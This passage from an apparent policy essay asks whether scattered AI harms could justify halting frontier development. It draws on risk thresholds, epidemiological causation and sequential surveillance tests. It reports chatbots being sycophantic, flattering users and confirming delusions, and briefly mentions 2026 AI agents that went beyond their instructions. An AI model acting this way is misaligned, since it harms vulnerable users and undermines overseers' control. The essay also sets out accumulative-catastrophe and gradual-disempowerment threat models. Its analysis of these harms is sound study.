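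Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed in 2001 that a risk of 50 or more deaths in a single event is intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Under the Dutch guideline for hazardous sites, the permitted chance falls with the square of the number of deaths, from 1 in 100,000 a year for ten or more deaths to 1 in 10 million for 100 or more. For 50 or more deaths, the Dutch limit is 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than the British one.

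The British criterion would not apply to 60 separate deaths a year, which would appear at the far left of the graph as 60 events that each killed one person. If a regulator extended the limit to single deaths with a slope of -1, it would allow one such accident in 100 years, and 60 a year would be 6,000 times too many. But the comparison is unfair, because the limit was meant for one industrial site and the chatbot has 100 million users. Regulators therefore also limit the risk to each individual, and the Health and Safety Executive regards one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. The average user's extra risk of 0.6 in a million is below that. If all 60 deaths were among the million heaviest users, though, their risk would be 60 times the benchmark. A tolerance for AI harm would have to cover the most exposed group as well as the average user.

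Rheinberger and Treich complain that these lines have little theory behind them. Applying one means judging each option by the worst point on its curve. A plant that stays just below the line at every accident size passes, while a plant that rises above it at one size fails, even if it is much safer at all the others and kills fewer people overall. Such a rule suits someone worried about a single disaster but is a poor way to limit total harm.

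Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that, when people's risks are independent, sharing a fixed total risk more equally makes large death tolls more likely. Suppose two people face a total risk of one expected death. If one is certain to die and the other is safe, exactly one dies. If each has a 50% chance of dying, the risk is shared more fairly, but both die with a probability of 1 in 4. Peter Fishburn studied the same conflict in 1984.

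Most people seem to prefer spreading risk fairly. In an experiment that Rheinberger and Treich describe, 53 people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could leave everyone with a 10% risk of death, or cut the risk to 5% for half the islanders and leave the rest at 15%. Ten deaths were expected either way, and 52 of the 53 chose equal risks, even though that made very high death tolls slightly more likely. Chatbot harm is probably more like the rejected option, with most of the danger falling on a vulnerable minority. A regulator who cared only about avoiding catastrophes would not object to this unequal risk.

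### What the public prefers

There is little evidence that the public wants large accidents to be given extra weight. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of life-and-death choices, of which 13 point towards accepting catastrophe risk, three point towards avoiding it, and three are mixed. In one study of 222 people, 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths on the London Underground would be worse in a single accident, and 67% thought they would be worse in separate ones.

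One reason may be blame. In another study, participants said afterwards that planners should be held responsible for repeated small accidents, but attributed rare large ones to chance. People who think this way might blame an AI company more for a long run of similar deaths than for one extraordinary attack.

Officials may weigh these harms differently from the public. A sample of 22 senior French administrators was strongly averse to catastrophes, and Swedish administrators were evenly split while the Swedish public preferred to prevent frequent single deaths. The type of hazard also matters, since a study of nuclear accidents found catastrophe aversion and a study of road accidents did not. AI could plausibly resemble either hazard. All these choices were hypothetical, and wording can reverse people's preferences. In an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% preferred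 a sure outcome to a gamble when researchers described the sure outcome as 200 people saved, but only 22% did when researchers described it as 400 deaths.

### Reasons to treat one large event as worse

Some analysts have tried to express the extra weight as a formula that raises the number of deaths in an event to a power. With a power of 2, an attack that kills 60 people counts as 3,600, while 60 separate deaths count as 60. With a power of 0.84, which one study estimated from choices about road accidents, the attack counts as 31.

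Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1984 that no formula based on the number of deaths can guide policy, because an accident matters partly as a signal of further danger. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families if everyone understands how railways fail. A small accident with an unfamiliar technology can matter far more if it suggests that the people in charge don't understand the risks. If this argument is right, a regulator should ask what an incident reveals about future harm and does not need to apply a multiplier to the death toll. OpenAI's 2026 pauses followed this reasoning.

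Overwhelmed services are a more practical reason to worry about concentrated harm. If 60 badly injured people arrive at one hospital in a night, some may die who would have survived had they arrived over a year. But if the attack and the scattered cases both end in 60 deaths, the total already includes those extra deaths, and adding the strain on the hospital would count them twice. Diffuse harm can also overload services, such as crisis lines and police fraud units, and nobody declares an emergency that would bring them extra staff.

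Every death is irreversible, so irreversibility, though often cited, does not make a catastrophe worse than the same number of scattered deaths. Concentrating the deaths makes them worse only when it destroys what the survivors would need in order to recover, such as a government or a whole community. Rheinberger and Treich quote an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein would address the first danger before the second, because losing two-thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. That seems right, but it has little bearing on 60 deaths in a country of 340 million. On a small scale, concentrating deaths can even be better. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a family of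 four who must fly, knowing that one of four planes is defective, should take the same plane, because each person's risk is unchanged and almost nobody is left bereaved.

At this scale, the 60 scattered deaths should therefore count as much under premise 1 as the 60 in the attack. Timing still matters, because a trigger that fires after the twentieth scattered death might prevent some of the remaining 40.

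Even when the total harm is equal, incidents can differ in how much they reveal, but the single large event isn't always more informative. An attack may show little except how determined the people who misused the model were. Sixty similar conversations that ended in death, with users who had never met, would be better evidence of a fault in the product. However, someone would first have to collect the conversations and notice the similarity, while the police will investigate an attack even if no one is keeping statistics.

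## What a halt on development would do about diffuse harm

Suppose investigators collected sixty such conversations and showed that one fault in the chatbot had contributed to every death. If the government responded by banning the training of new frontier models, the existing chatbot would keep running with the same fault. If deaths continued at sixty a year, about five people would die in each month of the halt.

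The main objection to a development halt as an answer to diffuse harm is that it leaves existing models in place. It can therefore meet premise 3 only by reducing some wider danger that the harm reveals. Premise 4, that milder measures would not suffice, is also hard to meet, because the developer could withdraw the faulty version, switch off a feature, block children's access or change how the model responds.

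### Fixing models that are already in use

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more prone to flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later, which amounts to a deployment halt on one version of one product.

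Some faults need more training to fix. In October 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. The share of acceptable responses to prompts related to psychosis rose from 27% to 92%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI built its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't describe ordinary conversations. They also don't show how many people came to less harm.

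New models can be safer too. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 25% of the conversations in which people asked its chatbot, Claude, for advice about relationships. Claude gave in more often when users argued with it, so Anthropic trained its next models on invented conversations in which users argued. It then gave the new models real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic, and graded what they wrote next. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't tell how much of the drop came from the new training data, since much else changed between the versions. Whatever the reason, a halt that stopped Opus 4.7 would have left people using the more sycophantic model.

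How much a halt would delay such improvements depends on which kinds of training it covers. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had five major updates after its launch. OpenAI produced them by post-training, which includes training an existing model further on examples of ideal responses. A ban on training runs above a set size, like the one Barnett proposes, could still allow small updates. A ban on all reinforcement learning, the stage of training that OpenAI paused for its latest models in August 2026, would probably block many of them. The government could exempt safety fixes, but inspectors would have to distinguish them from upgrades, which developers would have an incentive to mislabel.

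Milder measures also have limits. An age limit helps only if the harm falls largely on minors and the company can tell who they are. Changes to a model may not be enough either, as Anthropic acknowledges, because users often invite the responses that harm them. If these measures are not enough, the next step would be to restrict the product further, perhaps by suspending it for the users most at risk.

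### When harm reveals a lack of control

A supporter of a development halt can accept all of this and argue that the harm matters mainly as a signal, as Slovic and colleagues said of accidents. OpenAI did not intend to make GPT-4o sycophantic, and according to the news report *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, its tests before release missed the problem. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a company can't predict whether a routine update will make its model flatter people, its predictions about a far more capable model are hard to trust.

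One missed fault doesn't establish that much, though. OpenAI had asked its testers to concentrate on tone and style and had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, an omission that is easy to correct next time. The fault supports a conclusion about the next model only if the developer looked for it, tried to prevent it and failed, and will train the next model in much the same way.

It also matters whether the fault becomes more dangerous as models improve. This is fairly clear for the AI agents that went beyond their instructions in 2026, since a more capable agent would be better at getting around restrictions. It is less clear for sycophancy, because a more capable chatbot might be more persuasive when confirming a delusion but might also be better at noticing that the user is unwell.

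A regulator could test a developer's control over its models by asking it to forecast, before each release, how often the model will fail in specified ways. Suppose a developer predicts that its model will confirm a delusion in 1 conversation in 10,000, and the true rate is 1 in 1,000. If the developer is wrong by that much three releases in a row, it doesn't understand what its training does, even if few people were harmed. This would be a better trigger for a development halt than total harm, because it measures the developer's control, which is supposed to carry over to the next model. But a developer could be bad at forecasting conversations with distressed people and good at forecasting whether a model can help make a weapon. Failure at the first would justify checking its other forecasts before stopping its training.

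### Whether each new model widens the harm

Diffuse harm might also justify a development halt if each new model added to it. The most relevant evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

They define a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what somebody truly values, so they measured "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to have one of these effects. After a first model had screened out irrelevant conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each effect. The potential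 to distort beliefs was severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. It was severe for value judgements if users systematically left moral questions to Claude, and for actions if they handed it decisions in many parts of their lives.

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Anthropic puts the rates for value judgements and actions at about 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 6,000. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The researchers also found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had ended relationships or sent messages that they immediately regretted. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always tell the chatbot.

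These results do not show how many people were harmed, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately and could not follow what happened to the user afterwards. They also had no baseline, so a man who became convinced that his neighbours were spying on him might have reached the same conclusion without Claude. They checked the AI's ratings against human ones, and more than 95% were within one level of each other, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. The results cover one company's chatbot, and other models and their users may behave differently.

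The trend is even harder to interpret. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, close to the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A change in the model alone should have shown up at once, but the rise took several months, so the timing doesn't clearly support the idea that new models widen the harm.

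The mix of conversations that people rated may also have changed. For example, 1,000 rated conversations might include 50 that are potentially disempowering and 400 that are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes and the complaints disappear, the same 50 potentially disempowering conversations rise from 5% to 8.3% of the total. The researchers also found increases within the riskiest topics, so a shift between topics can't explain everything. They could not separate the remaining explanations, which include users becoming more willing to talk about personal problems.

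New models could plausibly get worse, because users gave potentially disempowering conversations more approval than average, and developers train models partly on what people prefer. To test whether such training encourages disempowering responses, the researchers used a preference model, which scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. They used Claude to create 360 prompts that invited disempowering responses, collected 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering answers among its picks hardly changed. At least on these artificial prompts, ordinary training would neither make the next model much worse nor fix the problem, so targeted training like that used by Anthropic on Opus 4.7 could still help.

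Total harm could still grow if safer models attracted more users. Suppose a new model halves the rate of harm but triples use, which raises total harm by 50%. A development halt wouldn't necessarily prevent a rise, because use of the old model could grow too. If use of the old model doubled and its rate of harm stayed the same, total harm would rise by 100%, and the halt would have made things worse. If the new model were no safer than the old one, total harm would rise by 200% without the halt and 100% with it, so the halt would be better. A regulator would therefore need to forecast both the rate of harm and the amount of use, because a rising total alone would not show that a halt was a good idea.

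### Harms that build up to a catastrophe

The case for a development halt is stronger if scattered harms can eventually cause something much worse than their sum. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system pursues a harmful goal and nobody can stop it. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived makes it collapse.

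Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the view of Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk. Ord reserves the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event and excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". He recognises that climate change is gradual and results from many people's choices, but Kasirzadeh notes that Ord does not extend the point to AI.

Kasirzadeh uses a scenario set in 2040 to illustrate how earlier harms can make later ones harder to recover from. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed trust in public information, insecure household devices have given criminals a way into important networks, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets crash, people who no longer trust official information don't cooperate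 with the emergency response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The blackout in this scenario would meet any definition of a discrete catastrophe, so it would set off a trigger that requires one, but too late. That is a good argument for paying attention to smaller harms beforehand, but a weaker one for halting development, since existing systems could do much of the damage. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development to address decisive risks. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

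*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process that needs no attack or collapse. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work. A government that relies on income tax needs its citizens to be productive and reasonably cooperative. If AI did most of the work and the government taxed AI companies instead, it could ignore its citizens much more easily, as governments that rely on oil revenue often can.

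If people lost influence in one area, they would find it harder to resist losing it in another. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend the money lobbying for rules that let them replace more. If the government then supported the unemployed, they would depend on the state for their income when it no longer relied on their taxes. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI disobeying an instruction, because companies and countries that handed decisions to AI would outcompete those that refused.

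A development halt suits this problem better than it suits chatbot harm, because the problem depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in nearly every kind of work. Halting development of more capable models would delay that. But companies could still make fuller use of the models they already had, and the delay would help only if governments used it to strengthen people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because anyone who evaded them would gain an advantage.

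### Why counting incidents would not work

The number of AI incidents would be a poor measure for a trigger based on either theory. Suppose criminals commit 100 AI-aided frauds in each of two years, imitating unrelated online shops in the first year and banks in the second. The count stays the same, but in the second year the harm compounds as customers stop answering their real banks. Gradual disempowerment might produce no incidents, since each step could look like an improvement, such as cheaper goods or a more efficient tax office.

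Kasirzadeh calls for monitoring how harms interact and for warning thresholds, but leaves both for later work. A measure based on her mechanism would track the ability to recover. Officials could record what share of genuine fraud warnings customers respond to, or how long hospitals take to restore normal service after cyberattacks of similar size. If recovery kept getting slower while the attacks stayed the same, some harm would be compounding. Showing that AI was responsible would take further work, and showing that the next model would make the problem worse would take still more.

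Kulveit and colleagues offer more specific measures, including AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. They set no thresholds and list the location of any tipping points as an open question. Labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60% for more than a century, so a fall to 40% would be hard to miss. But by then, companies and governments might rely on AI too heavily to accept a halt. The share of decisions made by AI should rise earlier, but it is easier to disguise, because a manager who approves every recommendation without reading it still appears to be in charge.

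Companies also hold most of the data on how people use chatbots. Anthropic has let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude's usage data. A public trigger would require similar access to every large developer's data.

### Which response fits which harm

The table compares the most suitable response to each kind of harm with what a development halt would contribute.

| Harm | Most suitable response | Effect of a development halt |
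|---|---|---|
| One faulty release | Withdraw that version | None on the fault, and possibly a slower fix |
| Continuing psychological harm from chatbots | Change the design, limit access by age or risk, and suspend the product if harm stays above a tolerance | Little, unless new models raise the rate of harm or attract many more vulnerable users |
| Fraud by many people using different models | Strengthen checks on payments and identity, and close offenders' accounts | Existing tools remain, but better ones arrive later |
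| Accumulating cyber losses | Repair vulnerable software and restrict access to the most capable models | More time for repairs, if the next model would find flaws faster than defenders could fix them |
| Repeated failure to predict or control models | Stop that developer's training until its forecasts improve | Directly addresses the danger |
| Harms that weaken society's ability to recover | Monitor recovery and strengthen the weakest systems | Slows new sources of disruption but leaves existing ones |
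| Gradual loss of human influence | Limit what institutions may delegate to AI and give people more say | Delays more capable substitutes for human work |

The scope of a development halt should depend on the reason for it. When one developer has repeatedly misjudged its own models, halting its competitors too would make sense only if they used the same methods or made the same errors. A halt in response to gradual disempowerment would need to cover multiple companies and countries. Halting one company would achieve almost nothing because its customers could buy AI from another, and a halt in one country would have a similar weakness.

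## The statistical evidence a cumulative trigger would need

To halt a product over diffuse harm, a regulator has to show that AI caused enough of the harm (premise 2) and that officials can measure the threshold (premise 5). Epidemiologists face a similar problem when a drug may have made a common illness slightly more common. They define a case, count the cases and the people who took the drug, estimate how many cases would have occurred without it, and subtract that number to get the excess. They then try to establish whether the drug caused the excess.

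### From a count to excess harm

Suppose a regulator suspects that long chatbot conversations are sending people to hospital with psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. "First hospital admission for psychosis" would be a much better case definition than "AI-related mental health crisis", because two people reading the same file could disagree about whether the second one fits. The regulator also has to keep the definition fixed, since broadening it would raise the count even if the harm hadn't changed.

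Suppose hospitals record 2,400 such admissions in a year among people who use the chatbot for at least two hours a day. To interpret that number, the regulator needs to know how many people use it that much. A chatbot with 500 cases among 50 million users would have a rate of 10 per million, while one with 100 cases among 2 million users would have a rate of 50 per million. AI incident databases that rely on news stories count cases but not users, so a regulator can't use them to tell whether a product has many cases because it is dangerous or because it is popular.

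If 10 million people use the chatbot for two hours a day, and 20 in every 100,000 would have gone to hospital with psychosis anyway, the baseline is 2,000 admissions and the excess is 400. Baselines can be large even for serious problems. In a case about the morning sickness drug Bendectin, the US federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit (1995) noted that 2–3% of babies have birth defects whether or not the mother took the drug.

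The relative risk (RR) is the rate among exposed people divided by the baseline rate. Here it is 24 per 100,000 divided by 20 per 100,000, or 1.2. The attributable fraction is (RR − 1)/RR, which is 0.2/1.2, or one sixth (about 17%). If the chatbot caused the excess, one sixth of the 2,400 admissions would not have happened without it, which gives the same 400. An RR of 2 gives an attributable fraction of 50%, and an RR of 10, roughly the figure for smoking and lung cancer, gives 90%.

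### Why courts often want a doubled risk

In a US civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused their own illness. Nobody can tell which 400 of the 2,400 patients the chatbot made ill, so each can show only a 17% chance that it caused their illness. That chance passes 50% when the RR passes 2. Some courts have therefore let a jury decide the cause of one person's illness when studies show an RR above 2, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011), a guide for judges.

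Other courts treat a relative risk (RR) of 2 as a minimum. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, quotes a ruling about the diabetes drug Actos and bladder cancer, which held that under California law epidemiological studies must show an RR above 2 to be "useful" to the jury. The studies in that case found ratios from 2.54 to 6.97, equivalent to attributable fractions from 61% to 86%. *Causality and Association* (2007) describes a stricter proposal, in which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval would have to exceed 2, so an estimate of 2.5 with an interval from 1.6 to 3.9 would fail.

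A few courts accept an RR below 2 if the plaintiff can rule out other causes. Suppose a disease normally affects 100 people in some group, 50 of them for genetic reasons, and a chemical adds another 50 cases. The RR is 1.5, so the chemical caused a third of the cases. But among patients who test negative for the genetic cause, the chemical caused 50 of the 100 cases. For them, any RR above 1.5 would make the chemical the more likely cause.

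The doubling rule also has a logical flaw. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) shows that the attributable fraction is only a lower bound on the probability that the exposure caused a given case, because a product can prevent some cases while causing others. The chatbot might have caused 400 admissions and prevented none, or caused 1,400 and prevented 1,000, perhaps by persuading other users to see a doctor early. Hospitals would record 2,400 admissions either way, but in the second version the chatbot caused 58% of them. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) argues that population data can at best give a range for this probability.

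This matters a great deal to a plaintiff but much less to a regulator considering a halt. Switching off the chatbot would prevent the 1,400 admissions it causes but allow the 1,000 it now prevents, so admissions would fall by 400 in both versions.

The calculation can also miss harm that would have happened anyway but that the chatbot hastened. If the chatbot brought admissions forward by six months, a study that counted admissions over several years might find almost no excess, even though the chatbot had affected every one of those patients.

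Requiring a doubled risk would be far too strict for a trigger. In the earlier example, where 10,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users would have died by suicide anyway, an RR of 1.05 would mean 500 extra deaths a year. Yet the attributable fraction would be less than 5%, so if all 10,500 families sued with no other evidence about the cause, every lawsuit could fail.

A small RR is also the most likely to be wrong. The National Academies quote epidemiologists who warn that an RR below 2 may easily come from an unnoticed bias, and mention others who want an RR of 3 before they take a result seriously. It is very hard to think of a bias large enough to produce the RR of 10 found for smoking. A trigger for diffuse harm would often have to rely on values like 1.2 or 1.05, where the evidence is weakest.

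A small average increase in risk can also hide a large increase for a few people. A relative risk of 1.5 might mean that 10% of users have five times their normal risk and the rest have 1.1 times theirs. The attributable fraction would be 80% in the first group and 9% in the second.

### When heavy users were already at higher risk

People who talk to a chatbot for hours a day may already be at higher risk for other reasons. Suppose people with depression have 100 hospital admissions per 100,000, everyone else has 10, and chatbot use changes neither rate. If 30% of heavy users are depressed, their overall rate is 37. If only 10% of other people are depressed, their overall rate is 19. The difference in depression alone produces an RR of 1.95, almost enough for a court that follows the doubling rule.

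Depression here is a confounder, a factor linked to both the exposure and the outcome. Researchers usually correct for a confounder by comparing people who are alike on that factor. Among depressed people the rate is 100 with or without heavy use, and among the rest it is 10 either way, so the apparent effect disappears. But this works only for factors that someone has recorded, and companies and hospitals seldom know how lonely a person was before they started using a chatbot.

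Psychosis may also lead to heavy chatbot use rather than result from it. Someone in the early stages might sleep badly and spend the night talking to a chatbot. Drug researchers face the same problem when doctors prescribe a drug for the first signs of an undiagnosed illness. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a check that compares prescriptions before and after the diagnosis. If there are more afterwards, researchers suspect that the illness led to the prescriptions. A regulator could compare chatbot use before and after hospital admission in the same way, though the hospital stay would itself affect use.

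A self-controlled study avoids part of the problem by comparing each patient's periods of heavy use with the same patient's other periods. This removes the effects of genes, sex and long-term health, which are the same in both, but not the effect of losing a job, which could lead to both heavy use and a crisis within the same month. The method suits hospital admissions better than deaths, because someone who has died has no later period to compare.

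The best solution is an experiment. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) points out that epidemiologists mostly have to rely on observation, because they can't ethically give people a suspected poison. AI companies can run an experiment by introducing a new safeguard to a random half of their users first. If 5 million heavy users had the safeguard and 5 million did not, and it removed the whole excess, there would be about 1,000 admissions in a year among those with the safeguard and 1,200 among those without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 trials. A serious obstacle is that the company would need access to hospital records to detect the gap.

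### Checking the figures every month

Officials monitoring a product would check new figures every month, and each check could produce a false alarm. If they tested each month's figures separately at the usual 5% false alarm rate, they would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing had changed. A sequential test requires stronger evidence so that the false alarm rate applies to the whole series of checks.

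The statistician Abraham Wald published the basic method in 1945. Drug researchers apply it to Poisson counts (counts of independent events that happen at some average rate). They choose one rate that would mean no problem and another that would mean a problem, then keep a running score of how much better the second rate fits the reports so far.

Suppose a regulator normally receives 100 reports of chatbot harm a month and wants to know whether the rate has risen to 120. It can track the score C ln(1.2) − 0.2E, where C is the number of reports so far and E is the number expected at the old rate. Each report adds about 0.18 to the score, and each month subtracts 20. The score therefore falls by about 1.8 a month if reports stay at 100 a month and rises by about 1.9 a month if they increase to 120.

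The alarm level depends on which errors the regulator will accept. If it accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise to 120 reports a month (the test's power), the alarm sounds when the score reaches ln(0.80/0.01) = 4.38. At 1.9 a month, this takes about two to three months. For example, if 118, 125 and 121 reports arrive in the first three months, the score is 1.5, then 4.3, then 6.4, so the alarm sounds in the third month.

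Wald's test also has a lower limit. If the score drops to ln(0.20/0.99), or about −1.6, the regulator accepts that the rate has not risen and the test ends. When the rate has not changed, this takes about a month, so a regulator who restarted the test each time would run it about a dozen times a year. The 1% chance of a false alarm applies to each run, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be roughly 11%.

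### More reports without more harm

Publicity could easily set off this alarm. Suppose the chatbot harms 1,000 people a month and 10% of them report it, which gives the usual 100 reports. If press coverage of a lawsuit raises that share to 12%, the regulator receives 120 reports a month and the alarm sounds in two to three months, although the chatbot is still harming 1,000 people a month.

Underreporting doesn't distort the trend in reports as long as the share of victims who report stays constant. If 10% always reported, 20% more reports would mean 20% more harm. But if that share rises, reports can increase even when harm hasn't. A falling share can hide an increase in harm. For example, if the number of people harmed rises from 1,000 to 1,200 a month while the share who report falls from 10% to 8.3%, the regulator still gets about 100 reports a month and has no reason to raise an alarm.

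Wald's test is also vulnerable to duplicate reports, because it treats each report as a separate event. If 25 people reported the same widely publicised death, their reports would add 4.6 to the score, enough to take it from zero past the alarm. Growth in use also raises the number of reports, even if the product is no more dangerous for each user. The regulator therefore has to decide in advance whether the trigger is for total harm or harm per user, and adjust E for growth only if it is for harm per user.

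Better record-keeping can have the same effect as publicity. When US researchers tried sequential tests on the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which monitors vaccines through health records, the older whole-cell vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis appeared to carry a lower risk of seizures than the newer acellular one. Trials before the newer vaccine's approval had suggested the opposite. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* explains that recorded seizure rates had changed greatly over time, most likely because data collection had improved.

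Sequential tests also usually assume that old data won't change, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out. Data from reports about AI often would. A coroner might rule months later that a death was an accident, or a company might find chat logs that link an old case to its product. The regulator would then have to correct a figure already used in several monthly tests.

### Correcting for an unknown effect and a biased baseline

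Wald's test works well only if the regulator guesses the size of the problem correctly. If the regulator sets the alternative at 120 reports a month, the score tends to fall whenever the true rate is below about 110. The regulator would therefore usually conclude that nothing had changed after a real rise to 105, even though that rise could mean hundreds of extra victims a year.

Martin Kulldorff and colleagues solved this with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which researchers now use widely to monitor vaccines. It replaces the fixed alternative with whichever higher rate fits the data best. For Poisson counts, with C reports observed and E expected, the score is C ln(C/E) − (C − E) when C exceeds E and zero otherwise. With 105 reports a month, the score would rise by about 0.12 a month on average, so it would take years to set off an alarm.

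To set the alarm level, researchers simulate the whole monitoring period, perhaps a million times, assuming no excess harm. They record the highest score in each simulation and choose a level that only 5% of those scores exceed. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* shows the method in use. Each month, the researchers used MaxSPRT to compare how often each illness occurred after vaccination with their estimate of how often it normally occurs.

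The standard version assumes that researchers know the baseline exactly. A regulator who had collected reports for only three months, at about 100 a month, could not rule out a true baseline of 110. If the baseline were 110, Wald's score would hover around zero instead of falling, and the chance of a false alarm would be far above 1%. A later version, the conditional MaxSPRT, allows for this uncertainty by including the historical counts in the test.

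None of these tests corrects a biased comparison, and more data only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong answer. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022) measured this bias for the 2009–10 H1N1 flu vaccine by applying their method to 93 "negative controls", which are conditions the vaccine could not have caused, such as bruised toes and hepatitis C. If vaccinated people seem to bruise their toes more often than expected, something is wrong with the comparison.

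Schuemie and colleagues then used the negative-control results to estimate the average bias and how much it varied, a method called empirical calibration. An apparent effect counts as evidence of harm only if it is larger than bias and chance together would normally produce. Suppose a study finds an RR of 1.2, whose natural logarithm is 0.18 with a standard error of 0.05. Without calibration, the estimated probability of a harmless product giving a result that high is less than 1 in 5,000. If the negative controls show an average bias of 0.10 on the log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.15, the calibrated probability is about 30%.

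They tested two designs on the vaccine data over nine monthly looks, aiming for a 5% false alarm rate. One compared vaccinated people with patients from the previous year, and the other was self-controlled. The table gives the percentage of negative controls that set off a false alarm.

| Correction | Comparison with previous year | Self-controlled comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
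| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

Bias was a bigger problem than repeated testing in the comparison with the previous year. An AI trigger could face the same problem, because the most obvious comparison is with the years before chatbots. The self-controlled design needed little correction, but the researchers knew this only because they had negative controls.

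In simulations with biased data, calibration often made the test miss more real harm. The vaccine study could not measure this because none of its 93 outcomes was a real side effect. Calibration also assumes that the suspected harm has the same kind of bias as the negative controls, which the researchers admit is "a leap of faith". For chatbots, appendicitis might be a reasonable negative control in hospital records, and a regulator could use billing complaints in a complaints database. If billing complaints also rose by 20% after the lawsuit, publicity would be the likely explanation. But news about suicide might prompt reports of psychological harm without affecting billing complaints.

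### A test that uses only individual reports

Hospital records will not show most fraud or unfair treatment, so a regulator may have little evidence except reports from the public. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, designed a sequential test that uses such reports to detect groups that a particular system harms more than others. They exclude catalogues of notable AI accidents because their method needs many individual reports about the same system.

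The test compares a group's share of reports with its share of users. If women over 65 make up 5% of loan applicants but 10% of complaints, they are overrepresented by a factor of 2. The researchers choose a threshold factor, β, and the test flags any group whose overrepresentation exceeds β by more than chance would explain. They must know each group's share of users, and the basic version assumes that reports arrive independently from a stable mix of people.

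A group's overrepresentation in reports shows greater harm only if the group isn't just more likely to report harm. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that each group's ratio of reports to actual harm is at most b times the average. If the test finds that a group is overrepresented by a factor of β, the group's true risk is at least β/b times the average. For example, if the test finds a factor of 1.75 and no group overreports by more than 25%, the group's risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times the average.

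Stronger assumptions allow an estimate of what share of the group was harmed. Suppose a group is overrepresented in the reports by a factor of 1.5, its unharmed members report as often as the average person, and its harmed members report twice as often. Then at least half of the group must have been harmed. But nobody can learn these reporting rates from the reports alone.

Dai and colleagues tried two versions of a test that counts each group's reports, and a third test based on betting. An imaginary gambler repeatedly bets that the next report will come from a given group, on terms that make no profit on average unless the group is overrepresented by more than β. A large profit is evidence of overrepresentation. With 29 groups and a 10% overall false alarm rate, the gambler's money has to grow 290-fold before the test flags a group. This threshold comes from a Bonferroni correction, which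 divides the 10% equally among the groups. In their experiments, the correction delayed alarms only slightly.

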